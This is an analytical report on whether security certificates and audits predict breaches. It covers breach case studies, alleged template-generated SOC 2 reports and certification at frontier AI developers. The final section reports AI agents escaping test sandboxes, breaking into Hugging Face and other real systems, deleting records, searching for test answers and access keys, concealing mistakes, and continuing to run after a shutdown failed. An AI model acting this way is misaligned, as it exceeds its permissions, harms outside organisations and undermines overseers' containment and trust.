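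Earlier studies that Malliouris and Simpson review support the same conclusion. Share prices rose after security investments that a company could use to win business, and in one of the studies they fell after investments meant only to improve security.

Deane and colleagues expected investors to value certified companies more highly because they are less risky, but the effect seems too large for that to be the whole explanation. The median company in their sample was worth about $6.9 billion, so a rise of 0.72% would add about $49 million. If such a company had a 5% chance each year of a $50 million breach, and certification halved that chance, it would save an average of $1.25 million a year. Even if the saving lasted forever, it would be worth only $12.5 million today at a 10% annual discount rate, about a quarter of the rise.

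There is some evidence that certified companies sell more. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, describes a study of 143 American listed companies by Podrecca and colleagues. The study linked ISO/IEC 27001 certification to higher profitability and labour productivity, and to better sales, particularly at international companies. Investors could therefore be right to welcome a certificate even if it has no effect on breaches.

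### Customers who distrust the seal

Some customers react badly to certificates. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 757 participants on the security and privacy seals that websites display. Participants who considered a seal unreliable, or doubted the organisation behind it, were more sceptical. Sceptical participants trusted the website's owner less and felt less protected, partly because they suspected the owner of using the seal to manipulate them. A company may therefore lose trust by displaying a seal, which usually costs $2,500 to $75,000 a year according to Lins and colleagues.

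This scepticism could help discipline certifiers, since the experiment suggests that customers care whether a certifier is honest and competent. But the experiment measured how people felt about seals, not whether they distrusted the right ones. A customer who has read about fake seals may also distrust a sound certifier.

Many people also misunderstand what a seal covers. Lins and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the organisation that issues a seal approved of the company's business practices. Edelman and TRUSTe disagreed over this kind of assumption.

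### A cushion after a breach

A certificate may also change how people judge a company after a data breach. *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* describes an online experiment with 202 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants reacted less negatively to a breach if the company held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from an independent certifier. This effect could be weaker if the certifier was connected to the firm that audited the company's accounts, apparently because participants noticed the conflict of interest.

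A good record on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning how a company treats society and the environment, also softened the reaction. Having both a certificate and a good CSR record brought no clear further benefit. A company's environmental record is weak evidence of its security, so part of the certificate's effect may come from general goodwill rather than from what investors have learned about security. The participants were also not professional investors with their own money at risk.

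Data from real markets offer some support. Özmen and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Garg and colleagues examined breaches and share-price crashes at American listed companies. Certification did not entirely prevent crashes, but it may have improved how investors reacted to a breach.

It can be reasonable for customers to forgive a certified company after a breach. In the earlier example of 1,000 suppliers, 80% were sound, and each year 2% of sound suppliers and 6% of unsound ones had a breach. Because a breach is three times as likely at an unsound supplier, it cuts the odds that a supplier is sound to a third of what they were. With the strict certifier, a certified supplier's odds fall from 24:1 to 8:1, so a customer can still be 89% confident that the supplier is sound and was unlucky, compared with 37% for an uncertified supplier. If the certifier passes everyone and sound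 and unsound suppliers are equally likely to apply, the figure after a breach is 57% with or without a certificate, so customers have no reason to be more forgiving of a certified supplier.

Undeserved sympathy could weaken a company's reason to prevent breaches. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million, and a monitoring system that costs $900,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of a breach by ten percentage points. The system saves $1 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. If a certificate makes customers and investors more forgiving, and this reduces the cost of a breach to $8 million, the system saves only $800,000 a year and is no longer worth buying.

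The experiment studied investors, not how companies respond to them, so this loss of incentive is still an untested prediction. A certifier could also prevent it by requiring the monitoring system, so the risk is greatest when people trust a certificate with few requirements.

### What certified companies report

Certified companies know more about their own security than investors do, but they have reason to defend what they spent on certification. Mirtsch and colleagues asked the 125 certified German companies in their survey why they had adopted ISO/IEC 27001 and what had changed. The companies rated each reason and result from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

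| | All | IT and communications companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons** | | | |
| To prevent incidents | 4.09 | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Customers asked for it | 3.94 | 4.37 | 3.29 |
| Response to a specific incident | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| **Results** | | | |
| Lower risk of incidents | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.12 |
| Higher sales | 3.11 | 3.51 | 2.53 |
| Lower internal costs from incidents | 2.56 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
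| Lower insurance premiums | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.83 |

Preventing incidents was the top reason overall, but IT and communications companies gave customer demand a higher score. Very few companies said they had adopted the standard because of a particular incident. If that is accurate, reverse causation may distort comparisons of ISO/IEC 27001 holders less than comparisons of security products, which companies often buy after an attack. However, companies may not like to admit that they acted only after a failure.

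The companies were confident that their risk had fallen, yet few saw lower costs from incidents. Mirtsch and colleagues explain that nobody notices the money saved when a breach is prevented. This is a fair explanation, but it also means that most companies can't know from experience whether their risk fell. As in the British government's evaluation of Cyber Essentials, their answers are mainly opinions. The researchers had asked for the person responsible for information security, who probably worked on the certification. Only 15.5% of the 806 companies they contacted gave a valid response.

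The low score for insurance premiums suggests that insurers don't believe ISO/IEC 27001 strongly predicts claims. If they did, competition should have led them to offer certified companies a discount. But 29 of the 125 companies didn't answer this question, and some of the others may have had no cyber insurance.

A later German survey comes closer to testing whether certification predicts breaches. According to Özmen and colleagues, Mirtsch (2023) found that certified companies had experienced fewer breaches than companies that follow ISO/IEC 27001 without a certificate. Özmen and colleagues don't report how large the difference was. Detection bias would normally make certified companies look worse, so the result supports the idea that they are safer. But the certificate may not be the reason, since companies willing to face an outside audit may have been more careful from the start. Companies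 without an audit may also overstate how closely they follow the standard.

### Who pays for SOC audits and who reads them

Demand for SOC reports comes mainly from companies that handle other companies' data. Schoenfeld found that 146 companies in the S&P 500, or 29%, had a SOC audit. The share was 62% in information technology and 48% in both finance and communications, but only 8% among producers of materials such as metals and chemicals. The average fee is an estimated $900,000 a year, equal to about 3,000 hours of an auditor's time at $300 an hour. That is about $131 million a year for all 146 companies.

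Schoenfeld argues in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that if managers choose rationally, the fees companies pay for these audits are a minimum estimate of the benefits. But those benefits go to the company that pays, which may need the report only to keep a contract. Some customers also need the report for their own financial audits, because the auditor may not give a clean opinion without evidence about the supplier's controls. High spending therefore shows that SOC reports are commercially valuable, but it doesn't show whether they predict incidents.

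Defenders of certificates can reply that experienced buyers don't rely on the badge, because they read the full report, which can describe the auditor's tests very specifically. In one report that Schoenfeld examined, the auditor watched an engineer try to log in to a machine without the necessary access. In another test, the auditor sampled software changes and checked that the company had kept its testing systems separate from the systems customers used. Amazon's report covered 114 services, so a customer could check whether the one it used was included.

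A hospital choosing a payroll supplier could check such a report to see whether the auditor tested who can open the file of bank details, and reject any supplier whose report omits this. Studies that only compare companies with and without a report could therefore underestimate how useful the reports are to careful readers.

These details are harder for outsiders to get. Some companies told Schoenfeld they'd had a SOC audit but wouldn't reveal the auditor's opinion, and others would give the full report only to someone with a corporate account. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates contain much less detail than SOC reports, and not all are public. Özmen and colleagues found that 35 of 97 large Finnish technology companies were certified, but only 18 had put the certificate on their website. Customers of the other 17 might have to ask what the certificate covered. In the German survey, only 54 of the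 125 companies had certified the whole organisation.

None of these studies measured how many buyers read the reports or whether those who do choose safer suppliers. A bank with its own security team probably gets more from a SOC report than a small shop that only checks that one exists. Even the bank has to trust that the auditor ran the tests honestly, because a report on invented tests can look as thorough as a real one.

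## Breaches at certified firms and unsound audits

Several well-known companies have lost customers' data soon after passing a security assessment. These cases can't show how often certified companies are breached. If 20,000 companies hold a certificate and 2% of them are breached each year, journalists can report on 400 such breaches a year, even if uncertified companies are breached twice as often. But investigators who examine a single case closely can learn why a certificate didn't reflect the company's actual security.

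### Three breaches and what the certificates covered

In late 2013, thieves copied the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Rahaman and colleagues note that Target was marked as compliant with the payment-card standard PCI DSS. It had passed its assessment in September, and the theft began in November. According to a 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, the thieves stole the login of a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network. They moved from there to the tills and installed software that copied each card as the customer swiped it. Target's monitoring software raised alarms, but staff didn't act on them in time.

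The assessment covered the tills, because they handled card data, but not the contractor's own computers. The assessor could also leave out Target's systems for suppliers if they were properly separated from the tills, and the attack showed that they weren't. An honest assessor could easily have missed the problem with the alarms, because in September they could confirm that the monitoring software was running, but not that staff would respond to its alarms two months later.

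Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. According to American prosecutors, attackers had broken into its corporate network in December 2007, using SQL injection on its website. They spent months looking for a way into the separate payment network and reached it soon after the assessment. They then recorded about 130 million card numbers. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009.

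Heartland therefore passed while intruders were already in its corporate network but had not yet reached the payment network. The payment network was in scope, but a corporate network that is properly separated from card data generally isn't. The standard also required companies to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks but not over their own, so Heartland could send them unencrypted across its internal network and still comply.

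A more recent case is LiteLLM, whose software gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, according to TechInformed. These were designed to collect passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them, and were online for about 40 minutes. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day, or about 97,000 times every 40 minutes, although many of those downloads may have been older versions.

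The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its software for security flaws. Someone had published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's release process didn't require a fixed, known version of the tool, and it stored permanent publishing credentials where a malicious program could read them.

LiteLLM said its cloud service was unaffected. If its certificates covered only that service, the failure was outside their scope. If they also covered the release process, an auditor should have asked about the scanner and the stored credentials, since the SOC 2 criteria include supplier management. LiteLLM offers its reports to enterprise customers on request, so most outsiders can't tell whether the certificates covered the release process.

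A third possibility is that nobody properly audited LiteLLM. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve, a start-up accused of supplying ready-made audit reports, had handled the company's certification. LiteLLM has since announced, without mentioning Delve, that it will seek new certificates with a different software vendor and independent auditors.

### Was any breached company compliant?

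The card industry has long maintained that breaches are not evidence against its standard. A spokesperson for the PCI Security Standards Council told Vaas (*Security Experts*, 2007) that no organisation compliant with the standard had ever suffered a breach. A Visa executive made much the same claim after the Heartland breach.

The 2007 statement concerned CardSystems, a payment processor whose breach exposed data on 40 million cardholders. CardSystems said that an independent assessor had audited it in December 2003 and that Visa had approved it in June 2004. The spokesperson replied that the audits were more than a year old by the time of the breach. CardSystems had also stored data from cards' magnetic stripes, which the standard forbids, so it couldn't have been compliant. But the US Federal Trade Commission later dated the break-in to September 2004, three months after Visa's approval.

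The claim is hard to refute because "compliant" can mean two things. Before a breach, it means that a company has passed its assessment, but afterwards it means that investigators who know how the attackers got in can't find any requirement the company had broken. PCI DSS covers patching, passwords, firewalls, secure programming and monitoring, so almost any successful attack will expose at least one violation. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009, about two months after the breach became public, and put it back that spring.

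If a card brand lists 100 certified companies and removes the five that suffer a breach, the remaining 95 will have no breaches, even if the assessments were useless. A shop choosing a payment processor in the summer of 2008 would have found Heartland on the list, so a fair test of the certificate has to use the list as it was then.

Even if investigators are right about every violation they find, the claim means little without a comparison to unbreached companies. Rahaman and colleagues found disqualifying flaws in 86% of the live shops they scanned, and presumably few of those shops had just been breached. At that rate, even if flaws had nothing to do with breaches, there would be a 22% chance (0.86^10) that ten breached shops would all have at least one. Investigators are also more likely to find flaws at a breached company because they search it more thoroughly than a remote scanner can.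 A better test would have the same investigators examine breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which.

The industry's best defence is that companies can fall out of compliance after an audit through no fault of the assessor. For example, an engineer may open a firewall for a test two months after the company passes and forget to close it. Verizon, which both assessed companies against the standard and investigated card breaches, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

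The council's point about CardSystems also has some merit, because thieves can't steal magnetic-stripe data that a company has deleted. But it doesn't apply to Heartland, which lost card numbers while using them to process payments.

If compliance usually lapses within a year, the standard may still be a good one, but a certificate issued ten months ago is weak evidence of a company's security today. This defence of the standard therefore weakens the case for relying on certificates. A hospital choosing a payroll supplier can see only the certificate, not whether the supplier complies on a given day.

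Blaming the breached company also diverts attention from its assessor. Bob Russo, the council's general manager, told Vaas that the council stayed out of forensics and left breaches to the card brands. The council therefore had no way to find out whether an assessor had passed a company carelessly, and no plans to investigate. By 2019, as described earlier, the council said it warned or removed scanning vendors after complaints.

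Jeremiah Grossman, the technology chief of one approved scanning vendor, said that in the meantime some customers wanted to argue about how serious a flaw was because they needed to pass. His company sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them more easily. His account is first-hand evidence, from someone who had lost business to the practice, that customers shop for lenient certifiers as Anderson predicted.

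### The Delve allegations

The three breached companies had claimed that an outsider checked them. Delve's accusers allege that hundreds of companies received SOC 2 reports describing tests that no auditor had carried out.

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver published *Delve*, a long analysis of leaked documents. Delve and DeepDelver agree on some of the facts.

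| Point | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | Delve left a spreadsheet of audit reports open to the public | An attacker bought the product under false pretences and stole the spreadsheet |
| Similar reports | Delve generated them from one template, including the auditor's conclusions | Overlap is normal, the templates come from auditors, and auditors write the final reports |
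| Ready-made board minutes and policies | Fake evidence that clients could accept with a click | Starting points for clients to edit |
| Auditors | Firms that sign whatever Delve sends them | Independent, licensed firms that other platforms also use |

The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver took a sentence about scanning devices from the part that is supposed to describe each company's own system and found it in 493 of the reports. An awkward sentence about cloud infrastructure also appeared in 493.

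The test results are stronger evidence than this shared wording. All 259 Type II reports in the leak had the same test procedures and conclusions. According to each one, the company had no security incidents, lost no customers and made no important staff changes, so the auditor couldn't test how it handled incidents, deleted departing customers' data or announced such changes. The same word was missing from the conclusion about incidents in every report.

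If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers through a three-month audit period, which is generous for a start-up, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000. If the leaked drafts are authentic, these conclusions can't all have come from real tests.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* points out that many companies adopt the same set of controls, so their reports overlap. That explains why two reports might list the same controls, but not why 259 companies got identical results. Delve also stresses that the leaked documents were drafts. By its own account, it gives clients a draft to edit before auditors test the controls and issue the final report, so the draft shouldn't contain test results.

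The main question is whether auditors changed the drafts after testing. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports the companies published and found no difference except the auditor's signature. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its company. DeepDelver is anonymous and openly hostile to Delve, so someone with access to the auditors' files needs to confirm these comparisons.

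In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote for both founders that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped any automation that interacts with audits, and offered free new audits to all active customers. Kaushik still rejected the accusations as a mix of fabricated claims, selective screenshots and data taken out of context, but he confirmed that the spreadsheet emailed to customers came from Delve. The contents of the reports can be judged regardless of how someone obtained the spreadsheet, though that does matter for judging the person's conduct.

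Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory, but that doesn't settle whether the accusations are true. In May 2026, Chio noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that they remained unproven. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers.

Accountants had warned of a similar problem before the accusations appeared. In the *Journal of Accountancy* article *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), Terry O'Brien, a director at an audit firm, described reports so alike that any five differed only in the client's logo. According to the article, most of the software vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign reports, so some have built networks of small firms that do. A few accountants may end up signing very large numbers of reports.

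Price competition makes unsound audits more likely. DeepDelver's company was first offered a SOC 2 package for $15,000. After mentioning a competitor, it paid $6,000 for a package that also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. If a skilled tester costs even $100 an hour, the penetration test alone should have cost $20,000. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan.

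Even a careful buyer can't tell from one report that an auditor used a template, because the pattern shows only when several reports are compared. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the American Institute of CPAs now tells accountants who review other firms' work to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 reports, often about five, when they see signs of elevated risk. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work probably doesn't meet professional standards. The firm may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

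Even if every accusation is true, nobody has shown that Delve's clients suffered more breaches than similar companies. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. If 2% of them had a breach each year, as hospitals did in the older American data, there would be about 34 cases a year even if their security were no worse than average, and LiteLLM could be one of them.

### Defence contractors' own scores

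American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must follow a NIST standard with 110 requirements. Since late 2020, they have generally had to grade themselves against it and report the score to the Pentagon. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which is 6 points below the maximum on a 313-point scale. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, which is 252 points below the maximum. According to the US Justice Department, the company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

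The government sued or investigated several contractors under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A whistleblower can start a case and receive a share of the money. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

| Contractor | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State University | $1.25 million, October 2024 | Failed to meet security requirements on 15 contracts and misstated when it would |
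| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | Left a false score on record, among other failures |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | Reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't really exist |

These settlements ended the cases without a court ruling on the allegations. The Georgia Tech case is partly about scope, because the government alleged that the score of 98 did not describe any system the university used for the military work. It also alleged that the laboratory doing that work had gone without antivirus software for years.

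The cases reached the Justice Department because something had gone wrong, so the 246-point gap at MORSECORP isn't typical of contractors in general. Rechecking a random sample of scores, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, would be a better guide. In 2019, before the scores existed, the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they didn't consistently use required protections such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. Because the group was small and chosen by auditors, the findings can't give a reliable rate either.

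The settlements also don't show that low scores lead to breaches. Under the False Claims Act, the government has to show that a contractor misled it, not that anyone stole data. Researchers could learn more by comparing the true scores of contractors that did and didn't suffer a breach, but the scores aren't public.

In November 2025, the Pentagon began adding a new certification programme to its contracts. It will require many contractors that handle sensitive information to pass an assessment by an outside company instead of assessing themselves, though others can still do their own. The contractor chooses and pays the outside assessor, as in the arrangement that produced lenient pollution audits in Gujarat. But the False Claims Act still applies, and it gives employees who know about a false assessment a strong reason to report it.

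### Four kinds of failure and their remedies

These cases involve four kinds of failure. Each needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Failure | Possible examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness was out of scope | Heartland's corporate network; LiteLLM's release process | Include every system that can reach the protected data |
| Compliance lapsed after the audit | Target's response to alarms | Frequent automated checks and surprise visits |
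| The auditor missed the weakness | CardSystems; the scanners that passed BuggyCart | Independent rechecks, with consequences for the auditor |
| Nobody carried out a real audit | MORSECORP; Delve's clients, if the accusations are true | Outside testing and penalties for false statements |

In some breaches of certified firms, the attackers came in through systems outside the audit's scope, so a more thorough audit of the systems in scope wouldn't have helped. The certifier, rather than the applicant, should decide which systems to include, starting from the data and working outwards to everything that connects to it. This would make certificates more expensive for companies with poorly separated networks, which would give those companies a reason to separate them.

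A more rigorous yearly audit wouldn't prevent a control from lapsing through an engineer's mistake the following month. Automated checks can catch an open firewall within hours, but they can't test whether staff will respond to an alarm. An assessor could test this by triggering a harmless alarm without warning and timing the response.

After a breach, a problem the assessor missed can look identical to one that arose after the audit. If CardSystems was already storing magnetic-stripe data in December 2003, its assessor missed it, but if the company began later, its compliance lapsed. An investigator needs the assessor's notes and the company's old records to tell which happened. Certifiers should have to keep their evidence and hand it over after a breach, because otherwise they can blame every failure on a lapse in compliance.

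Small merchants are normally never audited, and Rahaman and colleagues cite a figure that 85% of merchants sell less than $1 million a year online. Auditing all of them on site would cost too much, but checking a random few and heavily fining those that lied would be affordable. A stricter standard on its own could make matters worse, because it raises the cost of complying honestly but not the cost of falsely claiming to comply.

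## Certificates and incidents at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, get the same certificates as other software suppliers. A hospital that wants its staff to use a chatbot may ask the chatbot's maker for a SOC 2 report, and OpenAI and Anthropic can both provide one. In 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of these incidents happened in research and testing systems that the certificates don't appear to cover, so the incidents don't prove the certificates wrong.

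### What the developers have certified

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for businesses, schools and software developers. Six are in scope for a SOC 2 Type II report, ISO/IEC 27001 and the related privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. The other two, ChatGPT Business and a platform for voice and chat agents, are in scope for only two of the three. Two more products, for government customers, meet American public-sector standards. The list doesn't include the consumer version of ChatGPT or any system OpenAI uses for research or training.

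Even this product list leaves some doubt about the scope of OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It names at least six services, but according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the certificate supports three: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have added the others later, but a customer would have to read the certificate to be sure.

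Anthropic holds ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and has SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports. It lists them in an article about its commercial products, such as its API and the business version of its Claude models. Google has both certificates and SOC 2 reports for cloud and office software, including versions of its Gemini models. Meta sells little software to businesses, so it has less need to reassure business customers.

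| Developer | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API and ChatGPT business products | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, among others | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | Commercial products | Commercial products | Its AI management system |
| Google | Cloud and office products | Cloud and office products | Cloud and office products that use AI |

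In these descriptions, OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention stored model weights or training clusters, the large groups of computers on which they build models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief needs only one copy of them to have the model, and will look for the copy that is easiest to steal. An audit of the API may well examine the servers that run a released model, which have to hold its weights. But researchers may keep other copies elsewhere, and an unreleased model isn't part of any product.

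### What ISO/IEC 42001 checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three standards written for AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001 but has its own annex of 38 controls. The main addition is a requirement that the company assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

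Under the standard, a company planning to sell a model that tutors children would have to consider how the model could harm them, decide who is responsible for preventing this, document the data it used and plan how to handle complaints. The auditor would look for evidence that the company had done all this, but wouldn't normally test whether the model gives dangerous advice. The standard also sets no limit on how often the model may give such advice.

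Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. Schellman, an audit company accredited by an American national board, issued it. According to Anthropic, the certificate independently validates that the company has a comprehensive framework for managing AI risks, including rigorous testing and monitoring of its systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a testing programme and uses it, but a management audit isn't designed to answer the scientific question of whether the tests would reveal the most dangerous behaviour.

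OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate seems to come closest to covering research, because its scope includes models and OpenAI's role as an "AI producer". ISO uses this term for an organization that designs, develops, tests and supplies AI systems, so the certificate may cover how OpenAI develops the models in its products. It is less clear whether the certificate covers experimental models that OpenAI never intends to release, such as the one that caused the most serious incident of 2026.

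### Thieves, insiders and the models themselves

Most discussion of security at AI developers has concerned the theft of model weights. If a foreign government steals them, the developer can't get them back or stop the thief from removing the model's safeguards, whereas a company whose customer list is stolen can at least warn the customers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, proposes five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the last.

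| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Google DeepMind later used RAND's security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how strongly to protect a model's weights as the model becomes more capable. The levels specify which attackers the defences should stop, which SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 do not. A payroll supplier and an AI developer could both earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with defences at level 2. Those defences might be enough for the payroll supplier but not for the developer, whose weights a foreign intelligence service may want. RAND published the levels as guidance, without a body to certify companies against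 them.

Insiders are harder to stop than most outside attackers because they already have access. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023, when Google's cloud business already held security certificates.

The third threat is that a model acts outside its test environment. RAND's levels describe people trying to get in, whereas a model under test is already running on the company's computers with its permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names this as a risk alongside the theft of weights. Anthropic also describes reducing the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

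The public record for 2025 and 2026 includes many cases of models acting outside their tests but no confirmed theft of weights from a leading developer. A theft could have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Ordinary breaches

Some incidents at AI companies could have happened at any software company. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained users' chats and secret access keys. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a supplier that measured traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The data included the names and email addresses of some API customers, but no chats or passwords.

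Customers may never hear of a breach that doesn't involve their data. In April 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. Executives decided not to publicise the breach because the hacker had not obtained information about customers or partners, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which retells New York Times reporting. A count of that year's incidents based on company announcements would have missed it.

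### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI's research systems. In May 2026, the company was training experimental models as agents, which could take actions such as running programs. Many of these agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they did both by using weaknesses in a shared internal service.

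An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. They removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the service and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests, in which agents had to break into practice software. Within days, agents had found another way out, and some looked for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

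The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

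Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI investigated on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity, and connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. According to OpenAI, the incident didn't affect its customers' data or the operation of its products.

OpenAI's SOC 2 report could therefore be accurate. The latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. During that period, an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and agents gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, after the period ended. If the research systems had been in scope, the audit would have covered a period in which their isolation failed.

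OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks, the first time it had stopped part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### Incidents at outside testers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that all three happened in tests run with Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, and attributed all four to tests built by the same company.

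In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice system. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database |
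| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task |

Anthropic first described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

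The test environment should have been closed, and the model should have stopped when it saw signs that its targets were real. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed that the model might continue despite such signs. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

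Other developers had similar incidents. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, again after a configuration mistake. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into an outside system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the environment. In September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's models had also entered real companies' systems.

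Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave models internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which the models went beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another company's. The institute had named the networks in scope but hadn't told the models exactly how they could use the internet.

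### The second pause at OpenAI

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misconduct by its models, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models had concealed mistakes, looked for access keys they had no permission to use and uploaded files to public websites. Later that month, Fortune reported that agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

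OpenAI was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from American government websites. The agents don't appear to have revealed any non-public information, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, agents copied public information from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

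The event behind the second pause happened on 20 September. A research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face incident had not been enough, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

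The pause lasted until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new safeguards. The most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Would the certificates have covered these failures?

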